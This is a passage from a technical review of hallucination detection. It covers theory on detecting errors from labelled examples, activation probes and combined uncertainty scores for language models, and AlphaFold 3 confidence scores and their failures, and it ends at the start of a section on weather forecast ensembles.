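Labelled errors are hard to collect because someone has to find out which outputs are wrong. True statements are much easier to collect, for example from encyclopedias. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in an idealised setting, training a detector on true statements alone usually fails, but labelled false statements make detection possible.

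### The detection game

The proof concerns a game between a detector and an adversary. Both know a list of candidate *languages*, which are sets of statements. The adversary secretly picks one as the true language, and also picks the set of statements a model can produce. The model hallucinates if its set contains anything outside the true language.

The adversary then shows the detector true statements one by one, in any order, as long as every true statement eventually appears. After each one, the detector can check whether particular statements belong to a candidate language or to the model's set, and must decide whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if all its decisions are correct from some point on, even if it cannot identify that point.

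In the paper's example, the statements are whole numbers, and each candidate language is the set of multiples of some number. If the true language is the even numbers, a model that produces the multiples of 4 does not hallucinate, but one that produces the multiples of 3 does, because 3 is not even.

A detector can succeed with this list, although Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly remark that none can. Once the number 2 has appeared, it remains the smallest number shown, and the even numbers are the only language whose smallest member is 2. The detector can then check the model's outputs against the even numbers.

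The detector cannot win the game if the list instead contains the set of all whole numbers and, for each number, the set of all numbers except that one. Suppose the model can produce every number. It makes no errors if all numbers are true, but it hallucinates if one of them, say 7, is false. The adversary shows 1, 2, 3 and so on until the detector decides that the model does not hallucinate. The detector must eventually decide this, because all numbers may be true. The adversary then holds back the next number and shows later ones until the detector changes its decision. The detector must eventually do this too, because the missing number may be false. The adversary then shows the missing number and starts again. Every number eventually appears, so the model makes no errors, but the detector changes its decision infinitely often.

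### Why detection is as hard as identification

The general theorem is that a detector can succeed on a given list of candidate languages exactly when a learner can *identify* the true one. A learner identifies the true language if it eventually settles on that language after seeing only true statements.

As in the example of the even numbers, identification makes detection possible. At step *t*, the detector takes the learner's current guess and checks the first *t* statements in a fixed ordering of all statements. It reports a hallucination if the model can produce one outside the guessed language. Once the guess is right and the checks have reached the model's first false statement, if there is one, the decision stays correct.

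The reverse direction uses a detector to build a learner. The learner first discards every candidate that lacks a statement already shown. If the truth is the even numbers, this step removes the multiples of 3 as soon as 2 appears, but it never removes the set of all numbers, which contains everything the adversary can show. The learner therefore treats each remaining candidate as a model's output and runs the detector on it. A model that produced all numbers would hallucinate, so the detector eventually rejects that candidate. The learner chooses the first candidate on the list that passes both checks.

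Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 which lists allow identification, and few do. Detection from true examples alone is therefore usually impossible as well.

Labelled false statements remove the difficulty for every list. In this version of the game, the adversary shows every possible statement, marked true or false, and the detector reports a hallucination if the model can produce any statement marked false. Any falsehood the model can produce eventually appears with its label, so the detector finds it, and a model that can't produce falsehoods never triggers a false alarm.

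The winning detector only compares the model's outputs with a growing list of known errors. It never has to classify unlabelled statements, which is a detector's main task in practice.

The game also has no limit on time, computation or the number of labels. It leaves out prompts and assumes that every label is correct. Karbasi and colleagues argue that these simplifications strengthen the negative result, since real conditions are harder. The same reasoning weakens the positive result, which does not specify how many labels would be enough. The researchers list the effect of noisy labels as an open question.

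The negative result also concerns a stricter goal than most users have. It counts a model as hallucinating if the model makes even one false statement, so practically every language model would qualify. Users want to know which answers are probably wrong, and the theorem does not rule out a detector that is usually right about this. The theorem gives developers a reason to collect examples of errors, but only experiments can show whether a detector trained on them recognises new errors.

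### How a probe is built

Many such detectors are probes, which read a language model's activations. The network processes each token in a series of stages, called *layers*, and each layer produces a list of activations *h*, often thousands of numbers long. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

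*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Suppose there are only two activations, 1.5 and 0.5, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. The total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the probability of an error is about 0.82. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until the probabilities match the labels as well as possible.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built an early probe of this kind, with a small network instead of a single weighted sum. They collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. For most topics, they made false sentences by swapping in a value from another row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They ran each sentence through a language model and trained the probe to classify it as true or false from the activations of one layer.

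The probe was trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so it could not succeed by memorising facts about the test topic. Its average accuracy was 71% with OPT-6.7B and 83% with Llama 2 7B, against 50% for guessing. With Llama 2, accuracy ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. These figures are for the best of five layers, so they slightly overstate the probe's accuracy. A classifier of the same design that used embeddings from BERT, an older language model, reached only 54%, which suggests that wording alone was little help in telling true statements from false ones.

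The probe did less well on 245 sentences that OPT had written itself. Its best AUROC was 0.76, but its accuracy was only 64% because it rated too many sentences as true. When Azaria and Mitchell used 30% of the sentences to choose a new threshold, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%, so some of the errors came from the original threshold rather than from how the probe ranked the sentences.

### Finding invented names in long answers

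In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to locate invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, within long answers. The probes score each token as the model writes.

The researchers had language models answer questions that call for many specific details, including questions about medicine, court cases and famous people. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity in the answers and labelled it as supported, not supported or having insufficient information, which they counted as a hallucination. For the main experiments, they trained detectors on about 25,000 answers from five models.

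An entity often spans several tokens, and the error may be in only one of them, such as the last two digits in "born in 2002". The researchers therefore gave each entity the score of its highest-scoring token, and gradually shifted training from scoring every token correctly to getting this highest score right.

They also tried a stronger version that trains the probe together with a small set of extra weights throughout the language model (a technique called LoRA). The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The probes were not trained on HealthBench's medical questions or the mathematics problems. For the long answers, they used an adapted version of semantic entropy.

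| Test | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers (LongFact) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers (HealthBench) | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

For a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' advantage was smaller on tasks other than long answers. Semantic entropy beat the linear probe on mathematics (0.852 to 0.845) and token entropy beat it on trivia (0.938 to 0.918), but the LoRA probe did best on both.

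A linear probe adds almost no computation and leaves the language model unchanged, whereas LoRA can change what the model writes. Penalising differences between the original and altered models' token probabilities limited this effect. At a moderate penalty, the 8B model's outputs barely changed and the probe's AUROC on long factual answers was still 0.89.

The labels contain many errors. When the team planted mistakes in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, Claude found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. If Claude made errors at these rates on a text in which 20% of entities were invented, only about 56% of its "invented" labels would be correct. It would still label about 83% of all entities correctly, close to the 84% agreement the team measured between Claude and a human on 50 entities. Probes can learn some of Claude's labelling habits, which semantic entropy cannot,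 so their advantage on long answers may come partly from being tested on the same kind of labels.

Even when scored against these labels, the probes miss many errors. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the LoRA probe flagged 72% of invented entities in the 70B model's long factual answers, compared with 39% for semantic entropy. If 5% of the entities were invented, nearly three quarters of the probe's flags would be false alarms.

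Obeso and colleagues also used the scores to stop an answer as soon as any token looked too risky. On SimpleQA's factual questions, this made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also stopped about half of the correct answers. They consider the method too unreliable for production use. It can also miss errors that wrongly link two real entities, such as crediting a real book to a real author who didn't write it, because neither name is invented.

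### Training on labels from repeated answers

Labels can also come from the model's own sampled answers instead of from checking facts. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict whether a question would produce high or low semantic entropy. For each training question, they sampled ten answers, calculated their semantic entropy, and recorded the model's activations for one further answer. They split the entropies into "high" and "low" at the threshold that minimised variation within the two groups. The trained probe needs no repeated sampling and can even work from the question alone.

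The probes predicted high semantic entropy with AUROCs between about 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. When Llama 2 7B received a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell. The probe's predictions fell too, although the probe had not been trained on such passages. The highest AUROCs are less impressive because they came from a life-science collection with many yes-or-no questions. These allow few different answers, so a probe could do well by recognising the type of question.

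Probes trained to predict a model's uncertainty detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness labels when the questions were of the kinds used in training. On new kinds of questions they did better, by an average of 0.02 to 0.11 in AUROC, depending on the model and answer length. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to read from a model's activations than correctness because it is a property of the model itself, while correctness depends on outside facts. Correctness probes may also learn shortcuts, such as recognising a subject on which the model is usually wrong.

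The semantic entropy probes did not perform as well as semantic entropy calculated from ten new answers. Like semantic entropy, they miss errors that a model repeats every time, because such errors get the same "low entropy" label as well-known facts. Labels from sampling therefore do not provide the examples marked as false that the detection theorem relies on.

A developer can avoid this by checking the sampled answers against known solutions. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) used such checks to train models to predict, before answering, whether they could solve a problem. A mathematics problem counted as solvable if at least one of five attempts was right. The training used reinforcement learning to reward correct predictions, rather than adding a probe.

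The researchers measured success by macro-F1, which averages performance on solvable and unsolvable problems and is 1 for perfect predictions. On mathematics, the trained models scored 0.84 to 0.85, compared with 0.70 to 0.71 for separate probes. Training a model changes the ability it is supposed to predict, so they tested its problem-solving again afterwards. Models trained with reinforcement learning performed at about 101% of their original level on mathematics, while those given ordinary training on the bare labels performed at only 34% on average.

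### New topics, tasks and models

A probe can work on new topics and still fail when the form of a sentence changes. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that probes trained only on affirmative statements fail on negated ones, such as "Paris is not in France". *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found an extreme case in which probes that read early layers were nearly perfect on simple factual statements but had AUROCs near zero on their negations, meaning that they almost always scored false negations as more likely to be true than true ones.

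This may be because these probes detect whether two things belong together, such as Paris and France. That association makes an affirmative statement true and its negation false. Probes on middle layers did not have this problem. Training on both affirmative and negated statements also helps, and probes trained this way can work on new topics.

A probe may learn a feature that merely coincides with truth in its training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that such a probe can pass validation on familiar data, and that only test cases where the feature and truth differ expose the problem. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) includes a test of this kind, which separates what is true from what the user expects to hear. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly on this test and on lies meant to please the user. *LLM Knowledge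 is Brittle* (2025) altered the form of true and false statements and argues that models' representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance.

Transfer between tasks can also depend on the direction. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 AUROC below trivia-trained probes when tested on short trivia answers. Probes trained on trivia scored about 0.10 below the long-answer probes when tested on long answers, and more trivia examples did not close the gap. A developer checking long answers should therefore label long answers, even though short ones are easier.

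Transfer between models has been more successful. A probe can score another model's text if its own language model processes that text, although this takes extra computation. When Obeso and colleagues tried this with five models, AUROCs were typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when each probe scored its own model's answers. Probes on larger models performed better. All the probes performed worse on text from larger models, possibly because a smaller model has not learned some of the facts that the text states correctly.

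*Grounding Probes* (2026) supports this for answers based on a supplied document. Its probes read the activations of a separate observer model, and its test data contain answers from six other models to the same prompts. A probe trained without one model's answers could still do well on them because it had seen the other five models' answers to the same prompts. When the researchers also removed those prompts from training, the AUROC for the omitted model changed by only −0.003 on average, and by no more than 0.018 for any of the six.

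Errors caused by misleading documents are harder to detect. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, took passages that help answer factual questions and had a language model insert plausible errors. Three models often went from mostly answering a question correctly without a passage to consistently answering it wrongly with the altered one, and their token-level uncertainty tended to fall. A detector based on that uncertainty would miss many of these errors.

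Zhou and colleagues then compared detectors on three other sets of questions. A probe on the answer's final token had a mean AUROC of 0.77, as did their more elaborate probe, which averages the activations of tokens selected by uncertainty. Average token probability had a mean AUROC of 0.68. The results favour probes over token probabilities, but they do not show that a probe would catch the errors caused by misleading passages, because the questions were different.

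### Learning to combine several scores

Probes require access to activations, which customers of closed models usually lack. These customers can still use labels to learn how much weight to give each of the scores available to them. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, convert each score to a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means high confidence, and take a weighted average:

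combined score = Σ *w*ₖ · *s*ₖ,

where the weights *w*ₖ are zero or positive and add up to 1. The scores *s*ₖ can include agreement among repeated answers, token probabilities, and a language model's opinion of the answer. If an answer scores 0.9 for agreement and 0.5 for token probability, and the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the combined score is 0.78. A program tries different weights on a set of graded answers and keeps those that give the highest AUROC.

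A later version of *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* tested a weighted combination of scores on six question sets and four models. The combination beat the best single score in 18 of 24 comparisons by AUROC and in 16 of 24 by F1, which also depends on the choice of threshold. The best single score varied between question sets, so a developer would need graded answers even to choose a single score, and can use the same answers to set the weights.

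*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) extended the tests to computer code and long answers, and to more flexible ways of combining the scores. One of these, logistic regression, has the same form as a linear probe but takes the scores as its input. The best combination beat the best single score in 30 of 32 comparisons. Logistic regression often needed only 100 to 200 labelled answers to reach most of its final performance.

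The comparison uses the single score that did best on the test data, which favours the single scores. It also uses the best of four combination methods in each case, which gives the combinations some of the same advantage. The AUROCs in the table are averages over the five sets of short questions, calculated from the published results.

| Model | Best single score | Combination without token probabilities | Combination of one answer's token probabilities | Combination of all scores |
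|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.810 | 0.798 | 0.709 | 0.829 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.662 | 0.845 |
| GPT-4o | 0.788 | 0.795 | 0.787 | 0.817 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.755 | 0.755 | 0.756 | 0.785 |

Combining all the scores raised the AUROC by about 0.03 on average. Combinations without token probabilities had an average AUROC 0.02 to 0.05 below that of the full combination and about level with that of the best single score. Chauhan and colleagues describe them as nearly as effective because they beat the best single score that also excluded token probabilities in 19 of 20 comparisons. Token probabilities from a single answer were much less useful for the Gemini models than for the GPT models, so weights learned on one family may not suit another.

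The researchers tested each combination on new data by training it on one dataset and applying it to a related one. The pairs were two collections of mathematics problems, two of factual questions, two of programming tasks, and two sets of long answers, one about rivers and one about edible mushrooms. The transferred combination beat the best single score in 23 of 28 comparisons, tied in two and lost in three. Its AUROC was at most 0.03 lower than that of a combination trained on the new dataset.

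Learned combinations may transfer more easily than probes because they use a few scores with a similar meaning in every dataset, whereas a probe can use any of thousands of activations. But these tests changed the data only within a subject. Chauhan and colleagues did not apply weights learned on mathematics to factual questions, or weights learned on GPT-4o to Gemini's answers, and they warn that performance could fall much further in such cases. Since 100 or 200 labelled answers are often enough, a developer who changes the task or the model can label a new sample and relearn the weights.

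## Confidence scores in AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3, introduced by Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs in 2024, predicts the three-dimensional structures of molecules. It includes a detector trained on the program's errors. Laboratories have determined many such structures by experiment, so the developers could measure these errors directly instead of relying on ratings from people or another model.

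*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes how AlphaFold 3 works. A user enters the sequences of one or more protein, DNA or RNA chains and a chemical description of any small molecules or ions that may bind to them. The program predicts the position of every atom in the combined structure, or *complex*. Small molecules that bind to a protein are called *ligands* and include many drugs.

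The program first looks up the sequences of related proteins. From these and the input, it computes a table of numbers for every pair of *residues*, the amino acids that make up a protein chain. A diffusion model then uses the table to generate the atom positions. The program's main training data come from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimental structures.

### Invented structure in disordered regions

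Many proteins contain *intrinsically disordered* regions, which have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 usually drew these regions as long, loose ribbons that were easy to distinguish from folded structures.

AlphaFold 3's switch to a diffusion model made it more likely to predict a compact, plausible fold in a region that has none. A diffusion model outputs one sample from a distribution of possible structures, and each sample has sharp local detail even where the network is uncertain about the positions. Denoising also favours arrangements like those in the training data, most of which are stable because experiments often cannot locate atoms that keep moving. Abramson and colleagues call this error hallucination and consider it the biggest technical problem of the diffusion approach.

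Their main remedy was *cross-distillation*. They added structures predicted by AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 for complexes, to the training data. In those predictions, disordered regions appear as extended loops, and AlphaFold 3 learned to produce similar loops, which greatly reduced the invented structure. The loops are less misleading than a false fold, though they still don't accurately depict a disordered region, which takes many shapes.

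Some invented structure remains. Abramson and colleagues report that AlphaFold 3 typically gives such structure very low confidence, but that it can lack the ribbon-like look. A user who looks only at the shape may therefore be misled even when the confidence score is low.

### What the scores estimate

EMBL-EBI, the European Bioinformatics Institute, explains the main scores in its AlphaFold course. Distances are in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre.

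| Score | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| pLDDT | Accuracy of the structure around each atom, from 0 to 100 |
| PAE | Error in the position of one part relative to another, in Å |
| pTM | Accuracy of the whole structure, from 0 to 1 |
| ipTM | Accuracy of the molecules' positions relative to one another, from 0 to 1 |

The "p" in pLDDT stands for "predicted". Calculating the true score, LDDT, requires an experimental structure. *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* explains that LDDT measures how well a prediction preserves the distances between all pairs of atoms within 15 Å of each other in the experimental structure. The score is the average share of distances preserved within tolerances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å.

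Suppose an atom has four neighbours, and the predicted distances to them are wrong by 0.3, 0.8, 1.5 and 5 Å. The shares of these distances that fall within the four tolerances are 25%, 50%, 75% and 75%, so the LDDT, their average, is about 56. By convention, users treat a pLDDT above 70 as confident and one above 90 as very confident.

Because LDDT is local, two halves of a protein can each score well even if the prediction joins them at the wrong angle. PAE covers this case by estimating how far off one residue's position would be if the predicted and true structures were aligned at another residue.

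The pTM score condenses such errors into one number. Orr and Bateman (2026), in *Folding the unfoldable 2*, approximate it from the PAE values of a protein with *N* residues:

pTM = max over *i* of (1/*N*) Σⱼ 1/(1 + (PAEᵢⱼ/*d*₀)²),

where *d*₀ = 1.24 · ∛(max(*N*, 19) − 15) − 1.8. For a protein of 100 residues, *d*₀ is about 3.65 Å, so an expected error of 3.65 Å at every position gives a pTM of 0.5. The ipTM score applies the same idea to pairs of residues in different molecules.

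### Training the scores and ranking the samples

Diffusion models train on single denoising steps, which do not produce a finished structure whose errors can be measured. Abramson and colleagues therefore added a *mini-rollout*, which generates a whole structure during training, using larger steps than usual to save time. The program compares this structure with the experimental one to calculate the true errors. A separate part of the network, the *confidence head*, learns to predict those errors from the table of residue pairs.

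Like a probe, the trained confidence head can score a new prediction without an experimental structure.

In the standard procedure, the user runs the program with five random seeds and draws five diffusion samples for each, giving 25 structures. EMBL-EBI gives the formula for ranking them:

ranking score = 0.8 · ipTM + 0.2 · pTM + 0.5 · disorder − 100 · clash.

Here *disorder* is the fraction of the structure that looks disordered, and *clash* is 1 if many atoms overlap and 0 otherwise. Suppose two samples have no clashes and a pTM of 0.85. The first has an ipTM of 0.80 and is 10% disordered, so it scores 0.86. The second has an ipTM of 0.82 and no disorder, so it scores about 0.83. The first ranks higher despite its lower ipTM because the formula includes a bonus for disorder, which is meant to discourage invented structure.

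### Correcting Rathkopf's account

The 2025 version of Rathkopf's paper uses AlphaFold 3 as a leading example of how scientists can control corrosive hallucinations, meaning those that are disruptive and hard to anticipate. It gives two reasons for trusting the program that do not match how Abramson and colleagues describe it.

Rathkopf's main text describes pLDDT as the degree of local agreement among several samples, so that random errors show up as disagreement. His footnote correctly attributes it to a part of the network trained to predict errors. Each of the 25 structures gets its own pLDDT, and a single structure would get one too.

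*Comprehensive evaluation of AlphaFold/OpenFold prediction of experimentally unresolved proteins through novel metrics* found that different prediction programs disagreed most about atom positions where pLDDT was very low. But AlphaFold 3's samples can agree with each other and still be wrong. The protein cereblon is open when no ligand is bound and closed when certain ligands are. AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed form in both cases, and ten samples of the unbound protein were all closed.

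Abramson and colleagues trained AlphaFold 3 without AlphaFold 2's penalties for physically impossible structures, such as those with overlapping atoms, because the diffusion model learns realistic local geometry from the data. Rathkopf's second reason, that training penalised such structures, therefore does not apply to AlphaFold 3. Abramson and colleagues penalise overlaps only when ranking finished samples. In their main ligand test, they also penalised *chirality* errors, in which a group of atoms is the mirror image of what the user specified, but 4.4% of predictions still had one.

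Rathkopf concludes that pLDDT allows extrapolation that a distributional filter would prevent. A filter rejects structures that are unlike the training data, whereas pLDDT estimates error and can be high even for a structure unlike any known one. This part of the conclusion still holds after the corrections.

Neither agreement between repeated predictions nor physical penalties in training can justify relying on pLDDT for unfamiliar molecules. The score does not measure agreement, so it gives no fresh evidence that a new prediction is stable. Training did not include physical penalties, which would have added knowledge from outside the archive of known structures. The confidence head learned from the same kind of examples as the structure predictor, so it too may fail on unfamiliar molecules, and only tests can show how well it works on them.

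### How well confidence tracks accuracy

Abramson and colleagues compared the scores with accuracy on complexes released after the training data cutoff. Accuracy rose with confidence for proteins, DNA and RNA, and ligands. They did not exclude complexes that resembled the training data, so the comparison mainly tests familiar cases.

CASP16, a contest in which research groups predict structures that are not yet public, provided an independent test. Fadini, Studer and Read (2025), in *Model Quality Assessment for CASP16*, measured how far each group's pLDDT values were from the true LDDT on 93 protein domains. The top groups had all used AlphaFold 3, and a group that used it for every prediction came second. Fadini and colleagues conclude that AlphaFold 3's confidence estimates are more accurate than AlphaFold 2's, partly because it scores each atom instead of each residue.

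Researchers often use a predicted structure as a starting point for interpreting X-ray or microscope data. Giving less weight to the parts of the structure with low pLDDT raised the expected fit to such data from 13.0 to 17.6 on the assessors' scale.

For some repetitive sequences, AlphaFold 3's confidence scores improved on AlphaFold 2's, but its predicted structures did not. AlphaFold 2 confidently predicted that these sequences form β-solenoids, which are regular coils that they probably do not form. *AlphaFold 2, but not AlphaFold 3, predicts confident but unrealistic β-solenoid structures* reports that AlphaFold 3 produced even more of these coils, but with lower confidence.

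### Disordered proteins and proteins that do not exist

Gopalan and Narayanan (2025), in *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins*, compared AlphaFold 3's confidence scores (pLDDT) with DisProt, a database of experimental evidence on disorder. They chose 72 proteins that were more than 75% disordered and treated a residue as ordered if its pLDDT was above 70. This classification agreed with DisProt for 68% of residues. They classed 22% as hallucinations and the other 10% separately, because DisProt lists those residues as able to change from disordered to ordered.

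The 22% combines disordered residues with high scores and ordered residues with low scores, which are false alarms, so it is not the rate at which AlphaFold 3 confidently invents structure. Some of these low scores may be correct. *DisProt in 2024* points out that most experiments examine only one region of a protein, so residues with no record of disorder may still be disordered. Also, 45 of the 72 proteins had no record of a change from disorder to order, so every confident score on a disordered residue in them counted as a hallucination.

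The scores hardly varied between seeds, so rerunning the program would rarely have changed the warning. However, Gopalan and Narayanan did not compare the structures themselves, which may have varied more.

Many confident predictions for disordered proteins may show structures that the proteins adopt under other conditions. *DisProt in 2024* gives the example of calsequestrin-1, which is disordered alone but folds when it binds calcium. Gopalan and Narayanan repeated the predictions for 17 proteins with molecules they normally bind included, and 89% of residues kept the same classification, which suggests that the first predictions often showed the bound form. Such a structure is a hallucination only if the user takes it to show the protein alone, and pLDDT does not indicate the conditions under which the protein adopts that structure.

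This ambiguity affects many residues. *Systematic identification of conditionally folded intrinsically disordered regions by AlphaFold2* examined about 3.5 million human residues that another program predicted to be disordered, and found that AlphaFold 2 had given confident scores to 14.3% of them.

In a larger comparison, *Critical Assessment of Protein Intrinsic Disorder Round 3*, Mehdiabadi, Del Conte and colleagues (2025) ranked methods by how well they identified disordered residues in 319 proteins. The proteins came from new DisProt records that were not available when the methods were developed. AlphaFold 2's pLDDT ranked 11th and AlphaFold 3's ranked 13th. When the researchers inspected the structures, they found that AlphaFold 3 often gave higher scores to regions where AlphaFold 2 had been less confident.

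A measure of how exposed each residue is in the predicted structure identified disorder better than pLDDT did, with AUROCs of 0.950 for AlphaFold 2 and 0.947 for AlphaFold 3. The AlphaFold 3 result fits the purpose of cross-distillation.

These results are compatible with the good results from CASP16. LDDT can be calculated only for atoms whose positions have been determined experimentally, so CASP16 could not test the confidence scores in regions without such atoms. The confidence head also has no true LDDT to learn from in those regions, which may be why its scores are less reliable for disordered regions.

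Orr and Bateman tested sequences that should not fold. Software that searches genomes for genes sometimes reports a protein that no organism makes, and the AntiFam database collects these *spurious proteins*. AlphaFold 3 gave spurious sequences of up to 50 residues an average pLDDT of 80.7, compared with 71.2 from AlphaFold 2. But among sequences longer than 100 residues, a real protein had a higher pLDDT than a spurious one in more than 90% of pairs.

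For chains of fewer than 20 residues, pTM was below 0.1 even when pLDDT was above 80. The low pTM is largely a product of the formula rather than a useful warning. With 19 residues, *d*₀ is 0.17 Å, so an expected error of 1 Å at every position gives a pTM of about 0.03. A real protein of that length would also score poorly. Neither pTM nor pLDDT is therefore reliable for short sequences.

### Ligands that stay when the binding site is gone

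*Co-folding* means predicting the structure of a protein and its ligand together. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested whether AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs change their predictions when a binding site can no longer hold its ligand.

They started with the enzyme CDK2, which binds ATP, a negatively charged molecule that supplies cells with energy. They replaced all 11 residues that touch ATP, first with glycine, the smallest amino acid, then with the bulky phenylalanine, and finally with residues of very different size and polarity. They also ran physical simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay bound.

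| Replacement | ATP bound in simulation | Predictions of the four programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | ATP in its known position |
| Glycine | 42% | ATP in much the same position |
| Phenylalanine | 0% | ATP still in or near the site, sometimes overlapping the protein |
| Dissimilar residues | 0% | ATP still in the site, sometimes overlapping the protein |

The glycine result is weak evidence of an error, because the simulation suggests that ATP could still bind some of the time. The other two results are much stronger evidence. CDK2 with ATP was in the training data, but three of the four programs, including AlphaFold 3, behaved similarly on a second enzyme complex that was not in the training data.

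Masters and colleagues then made the same three changes to 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, 78% had the ligand within 2 Å of its experimental position before the changes, and 42% to 52% did afterwards, depending on the change. AlphaFold 3 therefore often gave high scores to predictions that placed the ligand in a site that probably no longer bound it. These percentages cover only high-scoring predictions, so they do not measure how often the changes lowered the score.

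Masters and colleagues suggest that the search for related sequences is the cause. Changing a few residues hardly affects which related sequences the program finds, so much of its input stays the same. The confidence head would share this weakness, because it uses the same table of residue pairs as the diffusion model.

A distributional filter might do no better, because the altered CDK2 differs from the original in only 11 of about 300 residues. A filter based on overall sequence similarity would probably accept it. Simulations or a count of overlapping atoms could reveal the problem, because they use physical knowledge that does not depend on the network.

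### Complexes unlike the training data

The altered proteins are artificial, but Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested extrapolation on real ones in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*. They used *Runs N' Poses*, a collection of 2,600 complexes released after the training cutoffs of AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs. For each complex, they found the most similar one in the training data, counting two complexes as similar only if their ligands had a similar shape and position in a similar binding site.

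All four programs were much more successful on complexes similar to the training data. Even when similarity was low, the programs usually found the right binding site and modelled the protein well, but they placed the ligand wrongly within the site. The unfamiliar complexes were not physically harder, since a conventional docking program, which fits a ligand into a supplied protein structure, did about equally well at every level of similarity when given the correct structure.

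Many other tests contain few unfamiliar complexes. In PoseBusters, the main ligand test for AlphaFold 3, 87% of the complexes had a similarity above 50 on a scale of 0 to 100. High scores on such a test are weak evidence of how well a model performs on new kinds of complex.

Škrinjar and colleagues tested the confidence scores in two ways. They first checked whether the best of the 25 structures generated for each complex was ranked first. The top-ranked structure was usually not much better than one chosen at random. The 25 often included a better structure, especially when they came from five seeds instead of one, but it was not ranked first.

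The second test compared predictions for different complexes. Škrinjar and colleagues chose the ipTM threshold that best separated correct from incorrect predictions (0.92 for AlphaFold 3) and applied it to equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. AlphaFold 3's ipTM classified less than 75% of them correctly. Boltz-1, a similar program with a redesigned confidence model, reached 70% to 90%, so better detection is possible without a much better generator.

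The accuracy of these verdicts did not appear to depend on similarity to the training data. This supports a limited form of Rathkopf's conclusion. The ipTM score was still of some use for identifying correct predictions far from the training data, all of which a strict distributional filter would have discarded.

A prediction with a high confidence score is less likely to be correct when more of the predictions are wrong. For example, a score threshold might accept 75% of correct predictions and reject 75% of incorrect ones. If 80% of all predictions are correct, about 92% of the accepted ones will be correct. If only 20% of all predictions are correct, that share falls to about 43%.

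New ligands do not always cause such a fall in accuracy. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* tested hundreds of ligands of a single enzyme, including some unlike those in the training data. AlphaFold 3 placed the centre of the ligand within 2.5 Å of its true position in 92% of 489 structures, compared with 80% for a docking program. This measure does not check the ligand's orientation. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* covered many proteins rather than one, and found that co-folding programs still had trouble with new binding positions.

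Distance from the training data is therefore useful even if nobody uses it to reject predictions. A researcher who finds no similar complex in the archive can require a higher confidence score or run a simulation or experiment before relying on the predicted position.

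## Ensembles in AI weather forecasting

Weather forecasters can check every prediction within days, so they can use thousands of past cases to measure how well a warning sign predicts error. Their main warning sign is disagreement within an ensemble, which here means many forecasts for the same period.

Forecasters need an ensemble because instruments observe only part of the atmosphere, and small errors in the starting conditions can grow into large ones within days. A single forecast shows only one possible outcome, so the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs its physics-based model 50 times from slightly different starting conditions. If ten of the 50 forecasts, or *members*, contain a storm, the forecast probability of a storm is 20%.

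### Comparing spread with error

An ensemble's *spread* is the standard deviation of its members. In a good ensemble, the real weather behaves like one more member. If the members and the outcome are independent draws from a distribution with variance *σ*², the mean of *M* members has an expected squared error of

*σ*² · (1 + 1/*M*).

With 50 members, the typical error of the mean (the root of the average squared error) is therefore only 1% larger than *σ*. Over many cases, the spread divided by the typical error should be close to 1. A lower ratio means the ensemble is overconfident.

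Suppose an ensemble has a spread of 1 °C on each of five days, and its mean misses the observed temperature by 3, 1, 0, 3 and 1 °C. The squared errors average 4, so the typical error is 2 °C and the ratio of spread to error is 0.5. Five days are too few to judge the ensemble, but if the ratio stayed at 0.5, it would badly understate risks. For bell-shaped distributions, it would forecast a 2.3% chance of a temperature more than 2 °C above its mean, when the real chance is about 16%.

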